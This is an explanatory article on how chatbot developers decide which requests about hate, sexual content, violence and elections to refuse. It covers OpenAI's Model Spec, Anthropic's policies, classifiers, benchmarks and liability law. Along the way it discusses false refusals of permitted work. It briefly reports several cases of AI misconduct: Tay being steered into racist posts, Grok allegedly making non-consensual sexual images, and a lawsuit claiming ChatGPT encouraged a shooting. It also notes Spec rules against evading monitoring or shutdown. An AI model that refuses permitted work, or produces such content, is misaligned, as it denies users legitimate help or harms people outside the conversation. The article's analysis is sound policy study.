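# Which harmful requests chatbots refuse: hate, sexual content, violence and election manipulation

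## How a request is judged: policies, model rules and account enforcement

General-purpose chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude attempt almost any task a user can describe, but their developers train them to decline some requests. A refusal is a response that declines all or part of a request. Nearly every developer blocks hateful content, some kinds of sexual content, incitement to violence and election manipulation, as well as help with weapons and computer crime. Incitement here means speech intended to cause violence or another unlawful act, not speech that only describes or depicts one.

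A chatbot might receive these four requests. A teenager wants a taunt containing a slur to use on a gay classmate. Another user wants a sexually explicit story about two adults on a train. A third wants a leaflet to persuade young people to join a violent group, and a fourth wants a notice falsely telling a town's residents that polling day has moved to Wednesday.

The taunt, the story and the leaflet resemble worked examples in the Model Spec, OpenAI's (2025) description of how its models should respond. In each case, OpenAI wants the model to do more than refuse. The model should offer the teenager jokes that put nobody down, write the train story without the explicit passages, and explain how recruitment leaflets work without writing one. A response that provides only the harmless part of what someone asked for is called a safe completion. Models also make false refusals, which means they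 turn away requests that their developer's rules allow.

### The leaflet, layer by layer

The person who wants the leaflet has broken a rule before any software checks the request. Every developer has a usage policy, which sets out what customers may do with its products, and enforces it with warnings, limits and bans. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in the version online in late November 2026, bars customers from using Claude to incite, facilitate or promote violent extremism or terrorism. The rule covers people who chat with Claude directly, operators (businesses or developers that build a product on someone else's model and can adjust its behaviour within set limits) and the operators' own customers. People who break or get around OpenAI's rules may lose access under its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November 2026.

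None of that stops the model from writing the leaflet when a user asks for it. The model itself has to decline, and developers describe how it should respond in a published document called a model specification. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that frontier developers around the world have begun to publish such documents, though little independent guidance exists for writing them. Under OpenAI's specification, a response that condemns the group and disowns its views but still supplies the leaflet is a violation, because the disclaimer leaves the leaflet unchanged. A compliant response declines, explains how such material works (an us-against-them story, a promise of belonging, pressure to act quickly), gives the warning signs of radicalisation and points to prevention programmes.

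A given model may not respond that way. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives four reasons. Training lags behind changes to the Spec, can teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and can never cover every situation users bring. A model may also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave incorrectly in a new situation. Some of the gap is deliberate, because OpenAI usually writes the Spec for zero to three months ahead.

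Developers therefore put more software around the model, such as classifiers. These are separate models that label requests or responses by category of harm so that the company can block or review them. A classifier may stop a leaflet that the chatbot would have written. Anthropic tells customers that real-time safeguards in its products may block or limit some outputs and that a block does not by itself indicate a violation, so it expects its filters to stop some requests that its policy permits.

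The last stage is account enforcement. Anthropic's Safeguards Team monitors use, and if it suspects a violation, the company may warn the customer, slow or limit the service, or suspend or end access. OpenAI uses automated monitoring to detect possible violations and, after human review, may refer a case to the police if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety. The model has no part in that decision. OpenAI instructs it not to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, so a chatbot that reported the would-be recruiter on its own initiative would violate the Spec.

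### What the model cannot know

The false polling notice is a harder case for the model than the leaflet. The leaflet's text shows that it recruits for a violent group, but a false notice that polling day is Wednesday reads exactly like a true one. To refuse it on good grounds, the model would need the real date and some evidence of whether the user means to post the notice around town or use it as a prop in a civics lesson. OpenAI concedes that the model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely has information about the user's full situation, intent or later use of the text.

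A company uses a usage policy to forbid conduct, including conduct long after the chat has ended, and a model specification to govern what its model writes in response to the text it is given. OpenAI writes in its Model Spec that some violations, such as spamming and scamming, are hard to deal with in the model because they are "about how content is used after it is generated". It handles them mainly at the system level, by blocking, monitoring and taking action against accounts.

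The polling notice belongs largely there. It is disinformation, which is false or misleading content that someone makes or spreads to deceive (misinformation is false content whatever the intent). It is also an attempt at demobilisation, which means using deception or intimidation to discourage people from voting or taking part in politics. Both developers forbid it as conduct. Anthropic bars false information about voting procedures and any use of deception to suppress turnout. OpenAI bans election interference and demobilisation in *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a help page that predates the November 2026 policy. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* repeats that the ban always applies, even to cartoon-style images. If the notice came from an influence operation (an organised effort to shape public opinion by deception, usually while hiding who is behind it), the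 best evidence would probably be the pattern of accounts and postings, which a model answering one message does not have.

Campaign speeches are a clearer example of the same division of labour. Under the October 2025 Spec, the model should write a persuasive speech for a candidate if a user asks. OpenAI still bars customers from using the product for political campaigning, which it explains as scaled campaign messaging, meaning mass-produced or automatically distributed content for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The same speech can therefore be allowed or a violation, depending on how many copies there are and where they go. Targeted persuasion, which is political messaging fitted to the traits of a particular person or demographic group, is easier for a model to refuse because the user normally has to describe the target to get such a message.

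The model can take a user's intent into account only when the user reveals it. OpenAI tells the model to refuse when a user indicates an illicit purpose, even if it would have given the same information in another context, reasoning that helping would implicitly endorse the purpose. When the purpose is unclear and no other rule forbids the response, the model should assume the best and comply. It should never question users about their intentions to decide whether to refuse. In OpenAI's example, the model should refuse someone who wants tips for getting away with shoplifting but help a shopkeeper who asks which methods to look out for, although a thief could pose as the shopkeeper. OpenAI calls this "not ideal" and treats the thief's deception as human misuse, to be handled under the usage policy. The drawback is that some thieves may get help, but preventing this would mean refusing every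 shopkeeper too.

### Content classes and authority levels

In the October 2025 text, OpenAI sorts the material that its models should not produce into three classes. Prohibited content, which consists only of sexual content involving minors, is off limits in every circumstance. Restricted content includes detailed instructions for causing serious harm, private personal data and targeted political persuasion. An educational or historical purpose does not make it acceptable, and the only exception is for text that users supply themselves. Sensitive content is acceptable in appropriate contexts, such as teaching, medicine, news or art. In all three classes, the same rules apply to text written backwards, in code or in another language.

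Each rule also has a level of authority, which determines who can change it. Root rules come only from the Model Spec and the detailed policies it contains, and nobody can override them in a conversation, not even OpenAI with a system message (an instruction the company adds). OpenAI can vary system-level rules by product or by the user's age, but operators and users cannot. Developer-level rules are defaults that an operator (OpenAI's term is "developer") may replace. A user or operator can override user-level rules with an explicit instruction. Below these are guidelines, on matters such as swearing, which even a hint in the context can override. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

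| Rule in the October 2025 Model Spec | Class | Level | Can context justify it? | May the model transform text the user supplies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | Prohibited | Root | No, though non-graphic educational discussion is acceptable | No |
| Detailed steps for serious harm | Restricted | Root | No | Yes, without corrections or missing steps |
| Targeted political persuasion | Restricted | Root | No | Yes |
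| Erotica and extreme gore | Sensitive | System | Yes | Yes |
| Praise or help for violent extremism | Sensitive | Root | Yes, if factual or critical | Yes |
| Hateful content about protected groups | Sensitive | Root | Yes, if analytical or educational | Yes |

A rule's class is easy to confuse with its level. The rules on hate and violent extremism are set at root level, even though their class, "sensitive", sounds like the mildest. An operator who builds a comedy app therefore cannot switch on slurs against a protected group (people defined by a trait such as race, religion, sex, sexual orientation or disability). A history teacher can still get a short, clearly marked quotation from old propaganda, because the rule already allows critical and educational use.

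Whether the model should write the taunt depends on the level of the rule that applies. The rule against gratuitous abuse of individuals is at user level, so if someone asks the model to mock their own height and bald patch, it should comply. If the taunt attacks a classmate for being gay, the root-level rule on hateful content applies, and no instruction can override it. The explicit story falls under a system-level rule, between the two. OpenAI wrote in October 2025 that it was exploring ways to let adults generate erotica while keeping a hard line against sexual deepfakes and other non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. OpenAI can make such a change for some products or age groups, but an operator cannot make it alone.

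Operators can therefore loosen very little in these categories. They have far more power to restrict what a chatbot does. A recipe app's assistant that declines to discuss sports news is following its operator's instructions, but a user may have trouble telling that refusal from one that OpenAI requires. Anthropic also makes some adjustments outside the conversation. Customers can apply for looser real-time safeguards in certain fields, and the programmes it names cover cybersecurity and the life sciences. It may also tailor use restrictions by contract for certain government customers.

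### Text that the user supplies

OpenAI says its models should comply with limited requests to translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode, format or correct the grammar of text that the user has directly provided, even if the result would otherwise count as restricted or sensitive. This exception does not cover prohibited content. For example, a volunteer forum moderator might paste in a post full of slurs and ask for a translation, or for a label saying which of the forum's rules it breaks. Without the exception, a model that applied the rule on hateful content strictly might refuse, since a faithful translation would contain the slurs.

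OpenAI bases this exception on added harm, meaning the harm a response makes possible beyond what the user could do without it. A user who can paste in a text already has it. Many simpler tools can translate it or check its spelling, and people who moderate or label content routinely need this help. For the same reason, the model may not add new disallowed material, fill in missing parts or correct dangerous instructions, because each would give users something they did not have. It also may not fetch a text from a title or web address that the user mentions. The exception covers only information, so the model may not carry out a forbidden action on the ground that it is merely "translating" the user's plan.

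The argument is hard to fault for classification, since a label is not new propaganda. It is less clear for translation, because a recruiter who already has a leaflet can do more harm by reaching readers of other languages. OpenAI's point about other tools partly answers this objection, since the recruiter could use ordinary translation software. If the recruiter states the purpose, the separate rule against helping with illicit behaviour still applies, because the exception does not override it. A recruiter who does not state the purpose may well get the translation, and OpenAI then has to rely on its usage policy and account monitoring to deal with the misuse. Fixing grammar raises a similar problem, since OpenAI lists it among the permitted changes, yet a leaflet without mistakes probably persuades more people than one full of them.

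### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI has revised the Spec at least twice since October 2025. An update on 18 August 2026 dealt mainly with teenagers' relationships with chatbots, false premises in questions, and outdated guidance, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The larger rewrite, on 29 October 2026, reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models which take more consequential actions need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

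Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the announcement: the chain of command, OpenAI's ranking of instructions, now falls under faithfulness to human intent, and minimising harm includes respecting firm safety boundaries. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that most rules remain defaults that users and operators can change, with firm limits only where OpenAI thinks people need protection. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that the company dropped most of its guidance on style and added a section on human oversight, under which the model should remain correctable and should not evade monitoring or shutdown.

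Mowshowitz (2026) makes the closest comparison of the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and finds them philosophically and practically similar. The red lines, OpenAI's commitments never to let its models facilitate harms such as terrorism or child abuse, have not changed, and the chain of command is fundamentally the same. However, OpenAI now explains the purpose of root rules with less emphasis on preventing physical harm and more on private information and breaches of the law, which Mowshowitz considers a mistake. A new instruction also bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly.

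The October 2025 text separates prohibited, restricted and sensitive content into three classes, but it is still unconfirmed whether OpenAI has kept them since. Constantin and KIberblick describe what OpenAI added and removed, but neither mentions the classes. Because the red lines are unchanged and the chain of command is nearly unchanged, OpenAI probably did not overturn the substance of the rules, though it may have renamed or regrouped the classes.

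Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. OpenAI had said in March that its examples often use a hard prompt near an important boundary. The leaflet with a disclaimer attached is a good example of that kind, because a reader can see exactly which excuse fails.

Anthropic's model specification, a constitution for Claude, relies more on the model's judgement than OpenAI's does. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's rules of action, and adds that the October revision, if anything, widened the contrast. Claude may therefore refuse a request after weighing the case itself, where OpenAI would point to a clause and a level. Anthropic's Usage Policy sets out the company's position category by category. Judgement is attractive because no list of clauses anticipates every request. OpenAI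 defends written rules by arguing that if "be helpful and safe" were the only rule, people could not debate which content a model should refuse, and the model would decide. This is an argument against having no rules, which Anthropic does not propose, and OpenAI itself accepts that explicit rules will never capture everything that matters in a model's behaviour.

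## Why developers single out these categories

People also use chatbots to cheat at school, write cruel break-up messages and find reckless investments. All of this can do harm, yet the October 2025 Model Spec has no root-level rule aimed at any of it, while hate, violent extremism and political manipulation each have one. OpenAI opens the document with three goals, which also appear in the February 2025 edition: to give people useful models, to prevent serious harm to users or others, and to "maintain OpenAI's license to operate by protecting it from legal and reputational harm". Because the second goal protects other people and the third protects OpenAI, they can be reasons to refuse different requests.

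### How far each reason reaches

Severity is the most obvious reason to refuse. Incitement to violence and child abuse material are clearly severe, because nobody can reverse a killing and a sexual image of a child may circulate for the rest of that child's life. A false polling notice can deprive each reader of only one vote, but officials can rarely rerun an election, so the combined loss may be permanent. A single slur is much harder to call severe, though years of them may do lasting damage, and a sex scene between two fictional adults is not severe. OpenAI gives its rule on insulting a protected group the same authority as its rule on helping terrorists, so severity is probably not its only concern.

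Harm to people outside the conversation is a better basis for sorting the examples. The gay classmate hasn't agreed to be mocked, unlike a man who asks a chatbot to joke about his own bald patch. The leaflet's eventual victims and the voters who miss polling day are also outside the conversation. So is a real woman shown in a fake nude, whereas the couple on the train are fictional. Developers cannot use this reason to justify refusing erotica to an adult who wants to read it alone. They also need to consider severity, because a harsh restaurant review hurts someone outside the conversation too.

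The law divides these categories in yet another way. Child abuse material is a crime almost everywhere, and so is direct incitement to violence in most countries. Lying about polling day is a crime in some places. A slur is usually lawful in the United States but can be a criminal insult in Germany, and adult erotica is lawful in most democracies. OpenAI handles local law under a separate system-level rule. If the model leaves something out only because local law requires it, it must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. OpenAI's rule on hateful content applies even where a slur is legal, so the rule must have some basis other than illegality.

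Scale matters because a popular chatbot deals with hundreds of millions of people. A newspaper that prints the wrong polling date misleads one town, but a model with the same error can repeat it to everyone who asks. One user with a chatbot can also produce messages faster than an office full of volunteers. Scale largely explains the election rules, which allow one campaign speech but not ten thousand automated ones, and it helps explain the harassment rules too. It adds little to the case against the leaflet, because even a single copy is dangerous. It adds nothing to the case against erotica, because the harm per person does not rise when a million people each read a separate story.

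Risk to the developer itself is the only explanation that fits all four categories. In March 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a chatbot on Twitter, within a day of its launch because users had got it to post racist messages. The episode embarrassed Microsoft even though users had supplied much of the racism. OpenAI's first Model Spec, of May 2024, put erotica, extreme gore, slurs and unsolicited swearing under one rule against content unsuitable for a professional setting. That grouping is an odd way to classify harms, but it makes sense because a bank would not want its customer-service assistant to write any of these things.

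That edition's default behaviours, listed in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, also included "discourage hate". By October 2025 OpenAI had separated the categories it used to group together, putting hate at root level, erotica at system level and swearing among the guidelines, roughly according to whether anyone outside the conversation gets hurt.

### Where the lists came from

Social networks wrote most of these rules first, to decide which posts to remove, and chatbot policies still contain some of their wording. Facebook's hate speech policy protected people from attacks based on religious affiliation, caste and serious disease, among other traits. Its parent company, Meta, uses the same three terms in the hate category of Llama Guard, a classifier for its Llama models, according to Llama's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) banned "coordinated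 inauthentic behavior", a phrase Facebook popularized in 2018 for networks of accounts that hid who ran them.

Developers copied these categories from social networks, whose rules deal with publication. A post can reach other people as soon as it goes up, so it is fair to assume harm to others. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader, who asked for it and decides whether anyone else sees it. The original justification for the rules therefore covers only some of what a chatbot writes.

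The early policies for businesses that built on these models were broad. In September 2023, Anthropic prohibited pornography, erotic chat, incitement, hate speech and disinformation campaigns, but also sports betting, multi-level marketing and plagiarism. It put political campaigning on a separate list of prohibited business uses, with social scoring and parole decisions. It had no clause specifically about false information on how to vote, but has since added one. Elections seem to have joined the list later than hate or sex, and the restrictions seem to have applied to political customers before they applied to text about elections.

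*Ethical and Social Risks of Harm from Language Models* (2021), by Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, describes 21 risks in six areas. It lists hateful and other toxic language under discrimination and exclusion, and disinformation that is cheaper to produce under malicious uses. Much of the researchers' concern about toxic language was that a model might reproduce it from its training data when nobody had asked for it. Developers address that problem by filtering or retraining, because there is no harmful request to refuse.

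Later lists served as labels for training and testing data. Allen AI's *26 Risks & Harms Taxonomy Resources for Foundation Models* catalogues many of them. BeaverTails, a dataset of questions and answers for aligning models, has 14 risk areas. One combines controversial topics with politics and, read broadly, would include much ordinary political conversation. A set of eight areas for assessing Chinese models has a separate category for insults. None of these lists began with a count of the harm chatbots had caused, which would have been hard to make before many people used chatbots.

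### AILuminate and Llama Guard

Two widely used lists show how much the definitions still differ. AILuminate is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops tests for AI systems. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a hidden set of 12,000 prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazards. Testers send the prompts to a chatbot, and a panel of other models judges the replies. Llama Guard 4 is a filter that labels a request or response safe or unsafe and gives the code of any category it violates.

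The lists have a common origin. Meta trained the previous version, Llama Guard 3, on an MLCommons list of 13 hazards and added a category for abuse of code-running tools, according to Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*. Llama Guard 3 had a separate category for elections, which Llama Guard 4 keeps. In AILuminate, MLCommons puts elections under "specialized advice", along with medicine, law and finance. The AI Alliance, an industry group, says version 1.1 of AILuminate still has twelve categories and focuses on activities that are usually illegal in most jurisdictions.

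| Subject | AILuminate v1.0 fails a response that | Llama Guard 4 flags content that |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | enables, encourages or endorses violent crime | enables, encourages or excuses violent crime |
| Hate | demeans or dehumanises people for sensitive personal traits | is hateful about listed traits, or perpetuates negative stereotypes |
| Adult sexual content | contains pornography or erotic chat | shows nude adults, or describes sex erotically or explicitly |
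| Non-consensual intimate imagery | enables or encourages people to share it | may fit a broader category, but the list does not name it |
| Elections | gives voting advice without a disclaimer | gives false information about electoral systems or voting |

The last row matters most for the false polling notice. Ghosh and colleagues tell the people who label responses to check for a disclaimer and to ignore whether election advice is true. A chatbot therefore fails if it gives the correct polling day without a disclaimer, and passes if it gives the wrong day but suggests checking with the authorities. That rule suits a benchmark meant for many countries, because annotators don't have to look up the date of every election, but it measures caution and hardly measures deception. Meta's definition depends on whether the information is false, which is the right test, but a classifier can apply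 it only if it has the correct date.

Neither list has a category for targeted persuasion, mass campaigning or networks of fake accounts, which are central to the developers' own election policies. A model could earn AILuminate's top grade without anyone testing it on these uses. The benchmark also judges one request and one reply at a time, so it could not detect a campaign made of many harmless-looking messages.

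MLCommons treats sexual content as a "contextual" hazard, harmful in some products and acceptable in others, and lets testers leave the category out. They cannot leave out hate. This fits the test of harm to outsiders well, because an adult can choose to use an erotic chatbot in private, while the target of a slur has no say. Ghosh and colleagues add that the taxonomy classifies hazardous content but does not assess the risk of actual harm. Copyright gets as many prompts as weapons of mass destruction, so the list should not be read as a ranking.

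### Who may be liable for what a chatbot writes

A user who posts a threat or a libel is responsible for it under ordinary law, even if a chatbot drafted it. It is harder to say when the developer that trained the model, or any operator that built the product, is responsible too, because a chatbot composes its own replies and much of internet law protects services that carry other people's words.

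In the United States, the main protection is Section 230, a 1996 statute that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. It does not protect a company that helped create the information, and it does not block federal criminal prosecutions. A chatbot's developer appears to at least help create each reply. Developers can argue that the user's prompt and other people's writing determine the reply, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

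Section 230 now gives less protection even to companies with a good claim to it. In August 2026, in *California v. Meta*, the federal appeals court for the western states held that a company cannot immediately appeal when a trial judge denies it this protection. Cope (2026) argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that the ruling will make lawsuits against services longer and costlier. Masnick (2026) objects in Techdirt that the judges turned an immunity from being sued into a mere defence against liability. The case concerned users' posts, but a chatbot developer that invoked Section 230 in those states would also have to wait to appeal a denial.

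Plaintiffs are meanwhile suing under ordinary law:

- **Defamation.** In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue Google over statements by Bard, its earlier chatbot, which allegedly included false accusations of sexual assault. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that the judge expected new legal questions later but decided this stage on established defamation precedents.
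- **Violence.** OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman whose husband died in the attack argues that the First Amendment does not protect the company.
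- **Sexual images.** A proposed class action accuses xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, of knowingly letting its Grok chatbot make non-consensual sexual images, some of them of children, and of training on the results, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

These are allegations, and none of the four reports describes a finding of liability. OpenAI's defence in the shooting case resembles its concession in the Model Spec that a model rarely knows a user's intent. A court could accept that defence for one ambiguous question but reject it for a long series of questions that reveal the user's intent.

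The German Regional Court of Munich temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above its search results. Moody (2026) explains in Techdirt that the court treated the summaries as Google's own content and so held the company directly responsible. The publishers had first sent Google a warning, and it had not responded properly.

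The European Union's Digital Services Act protects services that store information supplied by users, much as Section 230 does, but a service can lose that protection if it knows of illegal content and leaves it up. National law generally decides who is liable for text that a company's own software wrote. The Act also imposes duties to manage risk, whether or not anyone sues. The European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* that no AI chatbot had been designated before and that OpenAI had until the end of November 2026 to comply.

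Under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), OpenAI must now assess and reduce risks, submit to independent audits and give outsiders access to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that these duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, whose 159.1 million users are only some of ChatGPT's total. The risks such companies must examine include illegal content, effects on elections and public security, gender-based violence and harm to minors. This list is close to the developers' own, although much of the content it could cover is legal.

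The UK's Online Safety Act works mainly through a regulator, Ofcom, which can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. The Act's duties apply to services where users share content with each other, search services and providers of pornography. The Act therefore probably covers a chatbot that searches the web, but may not cover one that only talks to its user. In February 2026 the government said it would close this gap by applying the duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers.

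The law gives developers strong reasons to block sexual images of real people, some reason to worry about helping with violence, and very little reason to block a slur typed by an American adult. Some of developers' clearest legal setbacks have involved defamation, but a rule for refusing harmful requests would not have helped Google much, because a chatbot can invent an accusation in reply to an innocent question.

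### The case that refusal prevents almost nothing

A teenager can think of a cruel nickname without software, anyone can type a slur, and a false polling notice is one sentence long. If the chatbot refuses, the user writes the message anyway and the victim is no better off, while the chatbot also wrongly refuses people with legitimate reasons to ask. Complying therefore adds almost no harm, and critics can reach that conclusion without appealing to free expression.

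The objection gets stronger with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Their makers cannot watch what users do with them or close an account. Llama Guard is a separate program, so someone who runs a Llama model at home can leave it off. An operator can also rewrite its categories. If a developer's chatbot refuses to write a leaflet, a recruiter can get one from a free model in a minute, so the refusal perhaps causes only a short delay.

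MLCommons accepts part of this reasoning. Ghosh and colleagues allow general information that is common knowledge unless the user shows malicious intent, reasoning that a chatbot should have much the same latitude as a search engine. A reply goes too far if it supplies obscure facts or combines available facts into a plan of action. This approach works for information because people can ask whether a user could have found it elsewhere. A slur contains no information, so any good reason to refuse it must be a different one.

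### Volume and personalisation

One reply is that anyone can write a single insult without a chatbot, but almost anybody would need one to write ten thousand different insults. Suppose, for illustration, that one insult tailored to its target does 1 unit of harm.

If 19 in 20 teenagers who ask for a single taunt and are refused write one themselves, refusing prevents one taunt per 20 requests. Complying therefore adds 0.05 units of harm per request.

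A harasser with a list of 10,000 people and their public profiles would need 833 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to write each person an insult tailored to them at five minutes apiece. Hardly anyone would do that, but the harasser could paste one generic insult 10,000 times without AI. If a generic insult hurts half as much as a personal one, the total harm is 5,000 units without a chatbot and 10,000 with a chatbot writing personal insults. The chatbot adds 5,000 units of harm, 100,000 times as much as for the single taunt.

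Refusing prevents less harm when harassers can turn to open-weight models, but it still prevents some. If nine in ten such harassers switch to one after a refusal, refusing prevents an average of 500 units of harm per attempt, 10,000 times the figure for the taunt. The result depends much more on how much worse a personalised insult is assumed to be than a generic one. If a generic insult hurts 99 per cent as much, the chatbot adds only 100 units before anyone switches. Harassers can already send insults in bulk by copying and pasting, so nearly all of the harm the chatbot adds comes from personalisation. The same is true of political messages, so the added harm there depends on whether tailored messages persuade more people.

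I would not put much weight on this sum as an argument for refusing the teenager. Refusing single taunts does have some value, because the harasser may send 10,000 separate requests that each look like one, and a model that allowed single taunts as harmless would allow the whole batch. But when a developer can also count requests, limit their speed and close the account without refusing the teenager, volume is a better argument for monitoring than for refusals.

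Refusals probably matter most for people who cannot easily make the material themselves and will not go to the trouble of installing a model. A pupil who wants a fake nude of a classmate may well be one of them. Making a convincing one used to take skill with photo-editing software, so a chatbot's help adds a lot, and a refusal may be enough to end the attempt. This group does not include a teenager who wants to write a taunt, which takes no help, or an organised propaganda team with its own technical staff.

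### Complicity and other users

Another reply is that a developer can decline to take part in harm even when refusing won't prevent it. A printer may turn away a recruitment leaflet for the same reason, knowing that the shop next door will take the job. OpenAI applies this idea to a geometry question. If a user says they are building a bomb and asks for the volume of a sphere one metre in radius, the model should refuse, although any calculator gives the answer. If the user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb but shows no sign of wanting to build one, the model should answer. Answering adds about the same harm in both cases, and only the user's stated purpose differs.

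Complicity explains the rule on slurs better than any estimate of harm does, because someone who composes an insult for a bully takes part in the bullying. But evidence about harm cannot confirm or refute an argument from complicity, so a developer that relies on it should not also claim that its refusals make people safer. The argument is also weak where nobody is wronged, as with the story about the couple on the train.

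Developers can also point to the other people who use the product. The same model may answer a child's homework question, a bank's customers and a novelist, and if it readily uses slurs for one user, others may get them unasked. OpenAI says it imposes root-level rules, which nobody can change, only where it believes the broad range of developers and users needs them. The risk to other users is a good reason for a cautious default but a weaker reason for an unchangeable rule, since other users don't see an adult's private conversation and a developer can separate products by age or purpose. OpenAI has left itself room for such separation with erotica but not with hate.

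## Hateful content and slurs

In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI tells the model not to generate hateful content aimed at protected groups, including slurs, insults and any language that "demeans or dehumanizes". Neither an operator nor an adult user can switch off this rule. The model may still refer to or depict such content in a critical, analytical or educational context, as long as the response does not endorse it.

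Under that wording, the model should refuse only when the text targets people for a protected trait and demeans or dehumanises them, and the response would express that contempt rather than report it.

If a user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy", the attempt to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, is outdated and harmful, the model should write it. OpenAI marks a refusal as a violation because the paragraph attacks a practice, not a group of people. Harsh criticism of a religious doctrine should be allowed for the same reason, though a paragraph can shift from criticizing the doctrine to attacking its believers within a sentence or two.

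Another user asks the model to list reasons for putting Christians into camps. Even in dry prose without slurs, the list would treat Christians as people without rights. OpenAI wants the model to decline and offer to discuss religion's role in public life or the persecution of religious groups. Christians are a majority in the United States, and another of OpenAI's examples covers white people, so the rule protects majorities as well as minorities.

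### Using a slur and mentioning one

Philosophers distinguish between using a word and mentioning it. A boy who shouts a slur at a classmate uses it, while a chatbot that explains to his mother what the slur means and why it hurts only mentions it. OpenAI's exception for educational context allows such explanations.

Anderson and Lepore (2013) argue in *Slurring Words* that slurs offend because people have prohibited the words themselves, and that putting a slur in quotation marks does not lift the prohibition. If they are right, a model should explain a slur without printing it whenever the explanation works as well that way. Such an explanation would still give the mother what she needs, but it would be useless to a forum moderator who is compiling a blocklist and needs the exact spelling.

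Fiction falls in between, because the author is depicting a character's use of a slur. A novelist writing about Alabama in the 1950s, for example, may want a sheriff who uses one. OpenAI lists art among the contexts that can justify sensitive content in general, but its hate rule mentions only critical, analytical and educational contexts. A model could reasonably treat the sheriff's line as allowed or prohibited. The context probably counts as critical if the novel exposes the sheriff's cruelty, but probably not if the story is written for readers to enjoy that cruelty.

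### Taunts, adverts and old propaganda

Several of OpenAI's examples work as pairs, in which a small change to the request or the response changes the verdict.

Unlike the teenager's taunts, the jokes a man requests about his own height and bald patch are aimed at himself and don't involve a protected trait. Under OpenAI's text, the trait matters more than who the target is. If the man asked for insults about being gay, the rule on hate would still apply despite his consent, at least on a literal reading, so a gay comedian working on a stage act might get a refusal too.

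The reverse case, in which a teenager asks for taunts about a classmate's height, is more awkward for OpenAI. Only the user-level rule against gratuitous abuse would apply, and an explicit instruction can override it. OpenAI bans harassment in its usage policy and presumably doesn't want its model to help with this bullying, but the rule on abuse would not clearly stop the model from helping.

In another pair, a user wants a classified advert for a fun, active flatmate in Brooklyn. The model should write the advert as requested if the user adds "no parents", but if the user adds "no white people", it should leave out the exclusion and explain why. Neither advert insults anybody, so the example extends the hate rule beyond demeaning language to discrimination. In OpenAI's sample reply, the model gives discrimination as its reason for leaving out the exclusion.

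The line between the adverts also differs from the legal one. American federal housing law protects families with children as well as racial groups, although the federal appeals court for the western states held in 2012 that the law does not cover the choice of a flatmate. OpenAI seems to apply its own list of traits instead, which is simpler for a model than working out housing law for every city. As a result, a model can refuse one advert and write another that some local rule treats much the same way.

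The propaganda example appears under OpenAI's neighbouring rule on violent extremism, which also covers recruitment material. A user asks for an example of propaganda that compares an ethnic group to parasites, and for an explanation of the harm. Both sample responses contain the same short line about Jews from the 1930s. The acceptable response identifies the line as antisemitic propaganda and explains how it dehumanises people, while the unacceptable one describes it only as a common slogan in historical materials. The response therefore has to criticise the propaganda as well as say where it came from.

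That requirement suits this user, who asked for the criticism. It is less clear how to treat a historian who wants ten such quotations for an archive, with dates and no commentary. OpenAI allows depictions "from an objective point of view", which sounds like what the historian wants, yet it faults the bare quotation for lacking a critical frame. Adding a sentence of context to the list would probably satisfy the rule, though a historian of Nazism doesn't need to be told that Nazi propaganda was bad.

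### Reclaimed slurs, dialect and counter-speech

People often use slurs against their own group as terms of affection or defiance, and software handles this use poorly. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Kezar and colleagues, 2024) tested five language models on texts containing reclaimed slurs. The models did worst when the writer appeared to belong to the group that the slur targets. Their F1 scores on those texts were at most 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1 where missed cases and false alarms both lower the score.

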